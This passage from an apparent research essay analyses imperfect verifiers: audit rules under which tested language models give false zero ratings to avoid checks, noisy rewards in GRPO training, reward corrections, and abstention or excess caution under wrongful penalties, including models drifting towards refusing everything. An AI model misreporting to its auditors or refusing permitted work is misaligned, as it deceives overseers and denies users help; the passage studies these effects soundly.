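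Auditing every rating at the same odds, whatever the model reports, removes the problem. The penalty for measurement noise then falls equally on honest and dishonest ratings, so it cancels when the two are compared, as the wrongful penalty does for Lando's potential murderer. The false rating of 0 now loses an average of 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333 per check, four times as much as the honest rating.

Zhang and colleagues first confirmed this with a program that calculates the best report under each rule. Under proportional auditing, the program set 36.9% of the ratings to zero. It had no reason to hide parts that always or never changed the answer, since their measurement noise is zero. Under fixed odds, it reported every rating truthfully. Reserving a tenth of the audit budget for checks that ignore the ratings brought truthful reporting back to about 98%.

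They then gave the choice to five language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each prompt described the audit rule, told the model to maximise its expected reward, and listed possible reports, including a truthful one, one that rated everything at zero and one that exaggerated everything. When the prompt also gave the expected reward for each report, the models almost always chose the one with the highest reward, which was the zero report under proportional auditing and the truthful report under fixed odds. When the models had to work out the rewards from the rule, they adapted to it far less.

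The first of these results is weak evidence of strategic behaviour, because the models were told to pick the option with the highest reward shown, so they only had to find the largest number in a list. The second is more informative. The models made limited use of the description of proportional auditing, even though it included most of the answer, which is that the verifier would essentially never check a part rated 0. So it would be a mistake to assume that a deployed agent will calculate Js from a description of its verifier, even if it would act on the result once someone had calculated it.

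Zhang and colleagues also had the models play repeatedly, with a running score and feedback after each round. In these games, the models hid more and reported less accurately under proportional auditing than under fixed odds. The difference was clearest for the two strongest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where it appeared early in a 20-round game and persisted. Zhang and colleagues treat these results as evidence only of the direction of the effect, since the models did not settle on the best strategy.

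## What random errors do to reinforcement learning

Youden's index, J, also matters in training, even if the agent doesn't know that penalties exist. A verifier's errors reduce the effective penalty from s to Js in the compliance condition b ≤ Js, and during training they shrink the difference in advantage between good and bad responses. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how this affects a model trained with GRPO when the errors are random.

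### From verdicts to advantages

Suppose a policy answers a problem correctly with probability c. The verifier passes a correct response with probability 1 − w and a wrong one with probability m, so the average reward q is

q = c(1 − w) + (1 − c)m = m + Jc

The m at the front is a bonus that every response gets on average, right or wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes it. Good responses average 1 − w and bad ones average m, a difference of J. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for rewards of 0 and 1 is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, the average advantage of a good response therefore exceeds that of a bad one by

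J / σ

If a verifier has w = 0.1 and m = 0.2, then J = 0.7. For a policy that is right half the time, q is 0.55, σ is about 0.50 and the gap is 1.41. An accurate verifier would give a gap of 2, so the errors weaken the push towards good answers by 30%. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the two gaps are 1.86 and 3.33, a loss of 44%. The loss grows because an accurate verifier's σ shrinks as the policy nears perfection, which widens the gap, while wrongful penalties keep σ from shrinking as far. El Mansouri and colleagues show that in Dr. GRPO, the variant that skips the division by σ, the errors scale the average update by exactly J, however often the policy is right.

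Researchers had studied this problem in reinforcement learning before it arose with language models. Gupta and Joshi cite 2017 work by Everitt and colleagues on agents that observe a corrupted version of their true reward. A few corrupted states can make such an agent perform almost as badly as possible. In 2020, Wang and colleagues described random errors with a matrix that gives the probability of each observed reward given each true reward, and proposed estimators that correct for the errors. When there are only two possible rewards, the determinant of this matrix is J.

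### Three regimes

Rad and colleagues turn the advantage gap into an equation for how accuracy changes over training. In the simplest version, where each response is just good or bad, it is

dc/dt = η · (J / σ) · [c(1 − c)]²

where η is the learning rate. The factor c(1 − c) appears twice for different reasons. Training can compare good responses with bad ones only if the policy produces both, and a given change in the parameters moves a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction:

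- If J is above zero, accuracy rises towards 100%.
- If J is zero, accuracy has no tendency to move and only drifts by chance.
- If J is below zero, accuracy falls towards zero.

A policy that never answers a problem correctly stays at c = 0 even with a perfect verifier, because there is nothing to reinforce.

Rad and colleagues' main result, which they call "rate, not fate", is that as long as J is positive, noise changes only the speed of training and not the end point it heads toward. They estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as clean training.

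That estimate is about right for a policy that answers half its problems correctly, but too optimistic at higher accuracy. With w = m = 0.25, their equation implies that going from 50% to 90% accuracy takes about 2.4 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and going from 50% to 99% takes nearly five times as long. Wrongful penalties cause this slowdown. With a perfect verifier, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. Any positive w changes this to 1/t, because some correct answers keep failing and σ never shrinks to zero. Missed violations alone do not change the 1/t² decline.

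### Why a larger penalty changes nothing

In the deterrence model, a designer can make up for a low J by raising the penalty s. GRPO takes this option away when there are only two outcomes. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure costs s. If x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the reward is

r = (1 + s)x − s

Subtracting the group mean removes the −s. The standard deviation is 1 + s times that of x, so dividing by it removes the factor 1 + s. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the factor remains and multiplies every advantage. It strengthens updates from mistaken verdicts as much as those from correct ones, and J stays the same.

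### Experiments with artificial errors

To test the three regimes, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test suites' verdicts at random. They used groups of eight responses and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 updates. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

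| J | w | m | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative, as the equation predicts. The runs stopped while the noisy ones were well behind, so the claim about a common end point remains open, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about it. The collapse was surprisingly fast for a J of only −0.1. The researchers suggest this was because the failing model wrote longer answers, which hit the length limit and automatically scored zero. Those extra wrongful penalties would have lowered J further.

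In the two settings with J = 0.3, missed violations hurt more than wrongful penalties, and Rad and colleagues conclude that missed violations are especially dangerous. The gap formula explains this difference only when most answers are wrong. A verifier that passes 70% of wrong answers then adds much more random variation to the rewards than one that fails 70% of the few right ones. At 12.8% accuracy, σ is 0.44 in the first case and 0.19 in the second, so the advantage gaps are 0.68 and 1.56. (In groups of eight the difference is smaller, about 25%, because wrongful penalties leave many groups without a single pass.) Above 50% accuracy the order reverses, and wrongful penalties slow learning more. The experiment therefore supports a warning about missed violations only on problems that the policy usually gets wrong. Rad and colleagues also connect the result to the 1/t² and 1/t declines,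 but the setting that did worse has the faster decline, so that comparison suggests the opposite result.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested a stronger model, Qwen3 8B, on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They trained on 374 problems and evaluated on 90. A program's reward was the share of its three tests that it passed, and a response with no code block received a fixed penalty of 0.25. In their main experiment, a random draw for each prompt decided whether to flip every test result for all 16 responses. The model scored 0.487 before training. Each score below is an average over two evaluations late in training and three to six runs per setting.

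| Flip rate | J | Score | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

A verifier that errs a fifth of the time appears to lower scores very little here, although the intervals are consistent with a loss of almost 3 points and cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems. Plesner and colleagues say their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold. In a small check on graduate-level science questions, scores were also similar, at 0.600 after clean training and 0.603 with 30% flips, but each came from a single run.

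Flipping a whole group is also an unusually mild error. It reverses the sign of every advantage, so at a flip rate of p the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean one, and a group in which every response passed still gives no signal. Flipping the verdicts of individual responses changes their ranking and can give a single correct response a very large negative advantage. At a 10% flip rate, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.864 when Plesner and colleagues flipped responses individually and 0.891 when they flipped whole groups. For GLM4 9B, another open model, the scores were 0.866 and 0.900. Both models did worse with individual flips, though each had only one or two such runs.

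Plesner and colleagues also varied w and m separately, in 25 combinations, and the current version of their paper warns against reading much into the results. For each prompt, one random draw decided whether to fail all the correct results and another whether to pass all the incorrect ones. If only one of these happens, every response gets the same reward and the advantages vanish. If both happen, the advantages reverse. The probabilities are

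- (1 − w)(1 − m) that the advantages are unchanged
- wm that they reverse
- w + m − 2wm that they vanish

Swapping w and m changes none of these, so the experiment cannot show which error is worse. The best score was 0.896 with w = 50% and m = 5%, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. Because the two settings are equivalent, the difference shows how much single runs vary. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advice to prioritise precision (avoiding passing wrong answers), but this design can't support that advice.

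Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO, an older relative of GRPO, with no KL penalty. They flipped the reward for every response to a random share of the questions. With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Training failed when they flipped 50%. They flipped whole questions because they expected that flipping individual responses would only slow learning. Plesner and colleagues later found the opposite on code.

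The starting score of 5% makes this tolerance look more impressive than it is. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers entirely and rewarded the model for stock phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model repeated its reasoning until it ran out of space. Most of the gain from 5% evidently did not require checking whether answers were correct. The gain that did require it is much smaller, and a difference of nearly 4 points between clean and noisy training is large by comparison.

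El Mansouri and colleagues found far greater losses. They flipped individual verdicts while training small models with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set. In the noisy columns below, w = 20% and m = 10% for J = 0.7, and w = 40% and m = 30% for J = 0.3.

| Model | Test set | Clean | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
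| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

At J = 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27. No formula in J alone can produce both results.

### When a delay becomes a loss

Developers stop training when the budget runs out. If noise halves the speed of learning, the model will have learned less by then and will be less accurate. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, the model with J = 0.7 had gained 5.8 points by the end of training, compared with 8 points for clean training. More training might close such a gap.

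A KL penalty can make the gap permanent. It charges the policy for drifting from its starting model, with a weight β, and training comes to rest where this charge balances the pull of the reward. Errors weaken the pull, so the balance lies closer to the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the resting accuracy is strictly lower than with clean rewards, however long training lasts. For Dr. GRPO the balance has a simple form, in which the odds of a correct answer end up at

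starting odds × e^(J/β)

Suppose the starting model is right 20% of the time, so its odds are 0.25, and the KL penalty's weight β is 0.25. A perfect verifier multiplies the odds by e⁴, and accuracy settles at 93%. With J = 0.5, the multiplier is only e², and accuracy settles at 65%. With β = 0.05, both verifiers bring accuracy above 99.9%. A KL penalty therefore makes noise cause a serious permanent loss of accuracy only when β is large relative to J. When J is negative, Rad and colleagues show that the penalty helps by stopping the decline before accuracy reaches zero.

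The KL penalty and the fixed budget probably explain part of El Mansouri and colleagues' losses, and leaving out clipping may explain another part. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the accuracy of the uncorrected noisy run by about 6 points.

The equation for dc/dt describes the average update, but real groups contain only a handful of responses, so chance also moves the policy. GRPO gives the advantages the same overall spread however noisy the verdicts are, so errors shrink the informative part of each update without shrinking the random part. By the usual statistics of averaging, getting an equally clear signal then takes about 1/J² times as many responses, which is about 6 times as many at J = 0.4 and 25 times at J = 0.2. Chance matters especially for weak models, which start with little signal because few of their responses are right.

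This could explain a result that the equation doesn't predict. Gupta and Joshi report that in Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%. J was still 0.4, so learning should only have slowed. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weak reasoning. But general ability doesn't reliably predict how well a model tolerates errors, since the largest model in El Mansouri and colleagues' tests suffered one of the heaviest losses.

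### Gains from random rewards

When J is zero, training on the verdicts should achieve nothing. Gupta and Joshi report an exception, in which Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

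Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, the rule that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Without clipping, random rewards push each token's probability up as often as down, and the pushes cancel. With clipping, they no longer cancel completely. For a 50% flip rate, Plesner and colleagues show algebraically that the average push is zero while a token's probability stays within the permitted range, but is back towards that range once the probability has left it. Random rewards can therefore have a consistent effect, which according to Shao and colleagues is to strengthen habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often reasoned in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems.

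*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes instead that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report its main evidence, which is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also tested several misleading rewards, including coin flips and an inverted reward given only for wrong answers. On a benchmark free of contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this account by identifying layers inside the model through which such training switches it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

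*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. As Gupta and Joshi summarise it, the bias from clipping is too small to carry a learning signal, and sufficiently strong models outside the Qwen family can also improve. On this view, clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. The study also notes that its training data is not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This does not rule out memorisation, because memorised test problems would inflate the scores whatever data the model later trained on.

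Contamination best explains why the gains shrank on a newer test and why Llama did not benefit, but it does not explain the gains in other model families. The studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models, so more than one explanation may be right. Whatever the explanation, random rewards don't reliably help. They added only 0.6 points in Rad and colleagues' coding experiment, and training failed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for half their questions. A developer who wants to know whether a noisy verifier is good enough should also train a copy of the model with random rewards. If the copy improves just as much, the original model's improvement is not evidence that the verifier is good enough.

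A similar claim about wrong answer keys has not held up well. Earlier work had reported that training on "100% incorrect" answers reduced performance by only about 5%. A post by the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) on research by Zhu and Kang reported that many of these answers were in fact correct. With a properly cleaned set of wrong answers, the loss exceeded 9%. Gupta and Joshi add that when Zhu and Kang built wrong keys from a model's own mistakes, 16.4% of the "mistakes" were correct answers wrongly marked as errors, because the original key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

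### Correcting for known error rates

If a designer knows w and m, a formula can undo their effect on the average reward. The backward correction replaces each observed reward r with

(r − m) / J

For w = 0.1 and m = 0.2, a pass now earns 1.14 and a failure earns −0.29. A correct response, which passes 90% of the time, averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1. A wrong response, which passes 20% of the time, averages 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. These averages equal the rewards that a perfect verifier would give. Individual rewards are still noisy, and the noise grows as J shrinks because the formula divides by J.

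Standard GRPO would cancel this correction, as it cancels any change in the size of the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore apply it to Dr. GRPO, or replace σ in GRPO with an estimate of its error-free value. In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J if the designer uses one pair of rates for all problems, as El Mansouri and colleagues did. This restores the balance between the reward and the KL penalty but cannot identify the mistaken verdicts. A designer could get the same effect by cutting β to Jβ and raising the learning rate.

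With J = 0.7, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.4% to 71.2%, about a third of the way back to the clean score of 74.3%. It raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 59.8% to 71.0%, well above the clean score of 65.7%. Removing noise can't explain why Llama beat its clean score. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a form of regularisation. A simpler explanation may be that the clean run had too strong a KL penalty or too small a learning rate, and the larger advantages in the corrected run happened to compensate.

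They also tested reward models with natural errors, estimating w and m from a fifth of the training set.

| Model trained | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 72.6% | 74.9% |

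The gains on programming problems were 1.5 and 0.1 points. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the correction in standard GRPO without adjusting σ. By their algebra this gives the same advantages as no correction, yet with one reward model accuracy was 72.8% instead of 76.5%. If the two methods are equivalent, this 3.7-point drop must be mostly chance, although they read it as proof that σ needs adjusting. Differences of 2 or 3 points elsewhere in the paper could also be chance.

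Cai and colleagues propose a backward correction and a forward one, and the forward correction requires only w. One such weighting scores a pass as +w and a failure as −(1 − w). A correct response then averages zero, since it passes with probability 1 − w and fails with probability w. A wrong response averages −J. The average update is smaller than with a perfect verifier but points in the same direction. The correction suits rule-based checkers, whose errors are mostly wrongful penalties. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues estimate w during training by sending about 10% of the checker's rejections to a small language model. When the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the correction raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain over an ordinary rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

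Both corrections assume that errors are random. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys violate this assumption because they follow the model's own mistakes, and the forward correction failed on them even when it used the true error rates. Researchers have not tested either correction against errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

### A second opinion on rejections

*TinyV* (2025) addresses wrongful penalties more directly. It uses a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects, and the model can overturn those rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses in the study's audit were correct. The second check added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each training step take 6% longer. In another study, a similar combination of rules and a model added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%.

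A second check of this kind reduces w but can only increase m. Write w₂ and m₂ for the small model's error rates on the answers it sees. A correct answer now fails only if both checks reject it, and a wrong answer passes if either accepts it:

new w = w × w₂

new m = m + (1 − m) × m₂

The rule-based checker from MATH-500 has w = 10.4% and m = 0. If we add a second verifier as poor as the language model that Cai and colleagues measured, with w₂ = 16.2% and m₂ = 33.6%, the rate of wrongful penalties drops to 1.7%, but the rate of missed violations rises from zero to 33.6%, and J falls from 0.90 to 0.65. To raise J, this second verifier would have to pass fewer than 8.7% of wrong answers. *TinyV*'s gains suggest that its small model does better than that, but Gupta and Joshi point out that the study does not report its rate of missed violations.

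## Why wrongful penalties make agents hold back

In the deterrence model, an agent either follows a rule or breaks it, and in training a model always has to produce a response. Many agents can also stay out. A firm can leave a regulated market, a doctor can turn away a risky patient, and an AI agent can decline a question or avoid a closely monitored tool. If such an agent knows the rules, wrongful penalties both weaken deterrence and cause overdeterrence, in which the agent gives up acceptable and useful conduct because it might lead to a penalty.

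### What it costs to take part

Suppose an activity is worth v to an agent that follows the rules, and staying out is worth zero. The agent expects to lose ws to wrongful penalties, so it takes part only if v is greater than ws. In the earlier example, with w = 0.1 and m = 0.2, raising the penalty from 10 to 14.3 to restore deterrence also raises this expected loss from 1 to 1.43. An honest agent that values the activity at 1.2 would take part before the increase but stay out after it.

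The higher penalty doesn't necessarily remove the worst violators. An agent that also values the activity at 1.2 but gains 12 by breaking the rule expects 1.2 + 12 − 11.43 = 1.77, so it stays and breaks the rule. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken convictions reduce participation in an activity and mistaken acquittals increase it, so total participation may be too low or too high.

Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, includes this cost in a model of law enforcement. In the model, people do something harmless only if their benefit exceeds the expected wrongful sanction. A small expected sanction deters only acts of little benefit, but each increase deters more valuable ones. If the benefits are spread evenly, the total loss grows with the square of ws, so the increase from 1 to 1.43 roughly doubles the loss.

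The loss ws affects the agent's decision only because the agent can avoid it by staying out. If a monitor ended one session in ten at random, even when the agent did nothing, every option would carry the same loss and the agent's choice would not change.

An honest agent's risk of a wrongful penalty also depends on what triggers a check. Kaplow distinguishes monitoring, which examines harmless and harmful acts alike, from investigation, which starts only after someone has noticed harm. Answer checkers and test suites work like monitoring. Under investigation, an agent can be wrongly penalised for a harmless act only when someone else has caused harm, so fewer violations also mean fewer wrongful penalties.

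### Paying agents to take part

In 1986, the economist Ivan Png proposed a remedy that combines a higher penalty with a subsidy for the activity. Chakraborty and McAfee, in *Let the Punishment Fit the Crime*, describe Png's result as showing that correct incentives require both. In the running example, every agent that takes part receives a subsidy of 1.43.

| Scheme | Honest agent expects | Violator expects |
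|---|---|---|
| Perfect verifier, penalty 10 | v | v + b − 10 |
| Imperfect verifier, penalty 10 | v − 1 | v + b − 8 |
| Imperfect verifier, penalty 14.3 | v − 1.43 | v + b − 11.43 |
| Imperfect verifier, penalty 14.3, subsidy 1.43 | v | v + b − 10 |

The last row matches the first because the higher penalty restores the difference between complying and violating, and the subsidy restores the difference between complying and staying out. The subsidy doesn't weaken deterrence because violators and honest agents receive the same amount. The arithmetic is the same as in the backward correction for noisy rewards in training, applied to a penalty.

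The designer has to know both error rates to set these amounts. If errors are systematic, some honest agents are wrongly penalised more often than others, so a single subsidy can't suit them all. The subsidy also offsets only the average loss. An honest agent still has a one-in-ten chance of losing 14.3, so a risk-averse agent would need a subsidy of more than 1.43 to take part.

Chakraborty and McAfee examine when payments based on a noisy signal can reproduce the intended incentives for every risk-neutral agent, whatever it stands to gain. Their condition is that the signal distinguishes any two mixtures of conduct that the intended penalties treat differently. If a pass-or-fail monitor flags careless mistakes and deliberate sabotage equally often, no combination of penalties and subsidies based on its verdicts can punish sabotage more heavily than carelessness.

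### When to answer and when to abstain

Abstention is the simplest way for a language model to stay out. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1, a rejected answer costs L, and abstaining earns 0. With an accurate verifier, an answer that has probability c of being correct earns c − L(1 − c) on average. This is above zero when

c > t = L / (1 + L)

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls t Chow's threshold, after a 1970 paper by Chow. If L = 4, t is 0.8, so the agent should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, t is zero and any guess is worth making. *I-CALM* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that evaluations that don't penalise wrong answers discourage abstention.

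*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that evaluations state the confidence threshold in their instructions. Penalties for wrong answers have a long history in exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. But graders also make mistakes. The same paper notes that a language model used for grading may sometimes accept an incorrect bluff, which is a missed violation. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes the opposite error in exact-match grading, where a valid answer may fail because it is missing from the reference list.

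The effect of these errors on a well-informed agent follows from the scoring rule and the definitions of w and m. If errors are random and J is positive, the verifier accepts the answer with probability m + Jc. The agent should answer when that probability exceeds t, which means

c > (t − m) / J

For L = 4, the threshold changes as follows.

| w | m | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
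|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.80 |

With an accurate verifier, an agent that is 85% likely to be right gets an average score of 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.25, so it answers. With w = 0.1 and m = 0, the verifier accepts its answer only 76.5% of the time, and the average score falls to 0.765 − 4 × 0.235 = −0.175. The agent now does better to abstain, although its knowledge hasn't changed.

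Once w exceeds 0.2, the agent should never answer, even when it is certain to be right, because the verifier then accepts fewer than the 80% of correct answers needed to break even. In general, the limit on w is 1/(1 + L), so a larger penalty lowers the limit.

Missed violations make the agent bolder, because they give wrong answers a chance of earning a point. With m = 0.2 and no wrongful penalties, an answer is worth giving at 75% confidence. At the threshold of 0.8, the agent would be right four times as often as it was wrong, so a wrongful penalty has four times as many opportunities to occur as a missed violation. Cancelling the effect of w = 0.1 therefore takes m = 0.4, whereas in the compliance condition the two errors offset each other one for one. For any penalty L, the threshold stays at t only if m is L times w.

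*Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 as natural thresholds, which correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 by Chow's rule. (The paper pairs 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but that penalty gives a threshold of 0.67.) The table below applies these values to the rule-based checker from MATH-500 (w = 10.4%, m = 0).

| Intended threshold | Penalty L | Threshold with this checker | Largest w at which any answer pays |
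|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.56 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.84 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 9 | none: always abstain | 10% |

This checker's J is 0.90, but with a penalty of 9, an informed agent that solved every problem correctly would still score higher by abstaining. J alone therefore can't show whether a verifier is good enough for a scoring rule that allows abstention.

Systematic errors make the agent hold back selectively. For example, Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest problems but almost none to the easiest. With L = 4, an agent that is certain of its answer to one of the hardest problems expects a score of 0.51 − 4 × 0.49 = −1.45. If it knows the pattern, it will answer easy questions and abstain on hard ones, even those it could answer correctly.

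A designer who knows the verifier's error rates can restore the intended threshold. With w = 0.1 and m = 0, the verifier accepts 72% of answers that are 80% likely to be right. The agent breaks even on these answers if the penalty is 0.72 / 0.28, or about 2.6. The designer can instead keep the penalty at 4 and raise the reward for an accepted answer to 1.56, which works like Png's subsidy.

Wrongful penalties call for a smaller penalty here, whereas restoring deterrence called for a larger one. A firm that stops violating and starts complying can still be wrongly penalised, so the penalty must be larger to make complying more attractive than violating. An agent can avoid wrongful penalties entirely by not answering, so a larger penalty would give it more reason to hold back.

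The formula assumes an agent that has the correct values of w and m and calculates correctly. An agent given only the stated threshold would still answer at 85% confidence and lose points on average. Language models use their confidence to decide whether to answer, but they follow Chow's rule only roughly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 27B, given no explicit threshold, tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below 38.6%. Under the rule, that threshold would be optimal if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 0.63.

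When the instructions did state a threshold, the model gave its own confidence too little weight. In the statistical fit to its choices, an extra percentage point of confidence offset only about 0.66 points of threshold, so the model was moderately conservative. The noise-adjusted formula may therefore be better at predicting which way a deployed model's behaviour shifts than how far it shifts. Che and colleagues show that a model trained on the same scoring rule can instead drift towards refusing everything.

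### How much care to take

An agent either answers a question or doesn't, but many other choices are a matter of degree. A driver chooses a speed, and a coding agent chooses how thoroughly to test a change before submitting it. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) study people who must choose how careful to be without knowing exactly where a court will set the standard. Much the same analysis applies when the standard is clear but the verifier measures care with some error.

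Suppose a verifier requires 5 units of care, each unit costs the agent 1, and failing the check costs 10. The verifier's measurement has a normally distributed error, which is as likely to be too high as too low, with standard deviation σ. An agent that takes x units of care expects a total cost of

x + 10 × Φ((5 − x) / σ)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. The lowest-cost choice for each spread is:

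| Spread of the error (σ) | Care taken | Chance of a penalty | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0% | 5.00 |
| 1 | 6.66 | 5% | 7.14 |
| 2 | 7.35 | 12% | 8.55 |
| 3 | 7.27 | 23% | 9.52 |
| 4 | 0 | 89% | 8.94 |

With σ = 1, an agent that takes exactly 5 units of care fails half the time. One more unit cuts the chance of failing from 50% to 16%, which saves 3.4 and costs only 1. The agent adds care until the next bit would cost more than it saves, which happens at 6.66 units. With σ = 4, the verdict depends so much on luck that a unit of care never reduces the chance of failing by as much as 10 percentage points. No unit is worth its cost, so the agent takes no care and accepts a penalty nine times in ten. Care drops to zero abruptly as σ rises. At σ = 3 the agent is almost indifferent between 7.27 units and none, and at slightly larger values of σ it takes none.

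The errors in this example are unbiased, yet they produce either too much care or none. Calfee and Craswell explain the general result with two opposing incentives. Some careless people escape liability, which reduces the benefit of being careful. But greater care also lowers the chance of being held liable, so people will take extra care even after meeting the proper standard. Polinsky and Shavell say that people will take excessive precautions under fairly general conditions, and credit a 1986 article by Craswell and Calfee with first emphasising this.

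Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, explains why errors can lead to excessive care even though they only reduce compliance under the compliance condition. In that condition, an agent either complies or violates, so it can't further protect itself from penalties by complying more. When care comes in degrees, an agent can protect itself by taking extra care, and Schwartz concludes that errors usually lead to excessive care unless the errors vary a great deal.

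Agents also take excessive care only if the penalty jumps as soon as they fall short. Schwartz describes an objection by Kahan and Grady, who assume that a careless person pays only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. In Kahan's example, the best height for a cricket ground's fence is ten feet, but courts mistakenly require eleven. If the owner builds a ten-foot fence, the owner is liable only for balls that pass between ten and eleven feet up, since higher balls would have cleared either fence. Adding the extra foot would cost more than the harm those balls do, so the owner builds ten feet and pays for the harm.

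Calfee and Craswell also conclude that uncertainty under such a rule can lead only to too little care. Schwartz finds Kahan and Grady persuasive in principle but suspects that courts often award damages for all the harm, because they can't work out what would have happened anyway. A verifier creates the jump that leads to excessive care if it gives one fixed penalty for any failure, but not if it penalises in proportion to the shortfall.

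Reducing a fixed penalty is a poor way to reduce excessive care, at least in the example. With σ = 1, cutting the penalty from 10 to 7 lowers care only from 6.66 to 6.43, and if the penalty falls just below 7, the agent stops taking care altogether. Lowering the standard works better. If the verifier requires 3.34 units of care instead of 5, the agent takes 5. Calfee and Craswell discuss both adjustments for the law, but warn that little is known about how changing a nominal standard affects the spread of actual decisions.

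An agent that adjusts its care when uncertainty rises still bears most of the added cost. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that the extra risk of a penalty is a direct loss, while the benefit of fine-tuning care is tiny because the original level was already the best available. In the example, raising σ from 1 to 1.1 increases the agent's expected cost by 0.171 if it leaves its care unchanged and by 0.163 if it adjusts.

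Uncertainty about the standard can therefore make agents give up an activity, just as wrongful penalties under a clear rule can. An activity worth 6 is worthwhile when compliance costs 5, but not when a noisy verifier raises the total cost to 7.14. Baker and Raskolnikov use this reasoning to explain why large, well-advised companies lobby for clear rules and will accept less favourable rules in exchange for clarity.

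### Evidence that people hold back

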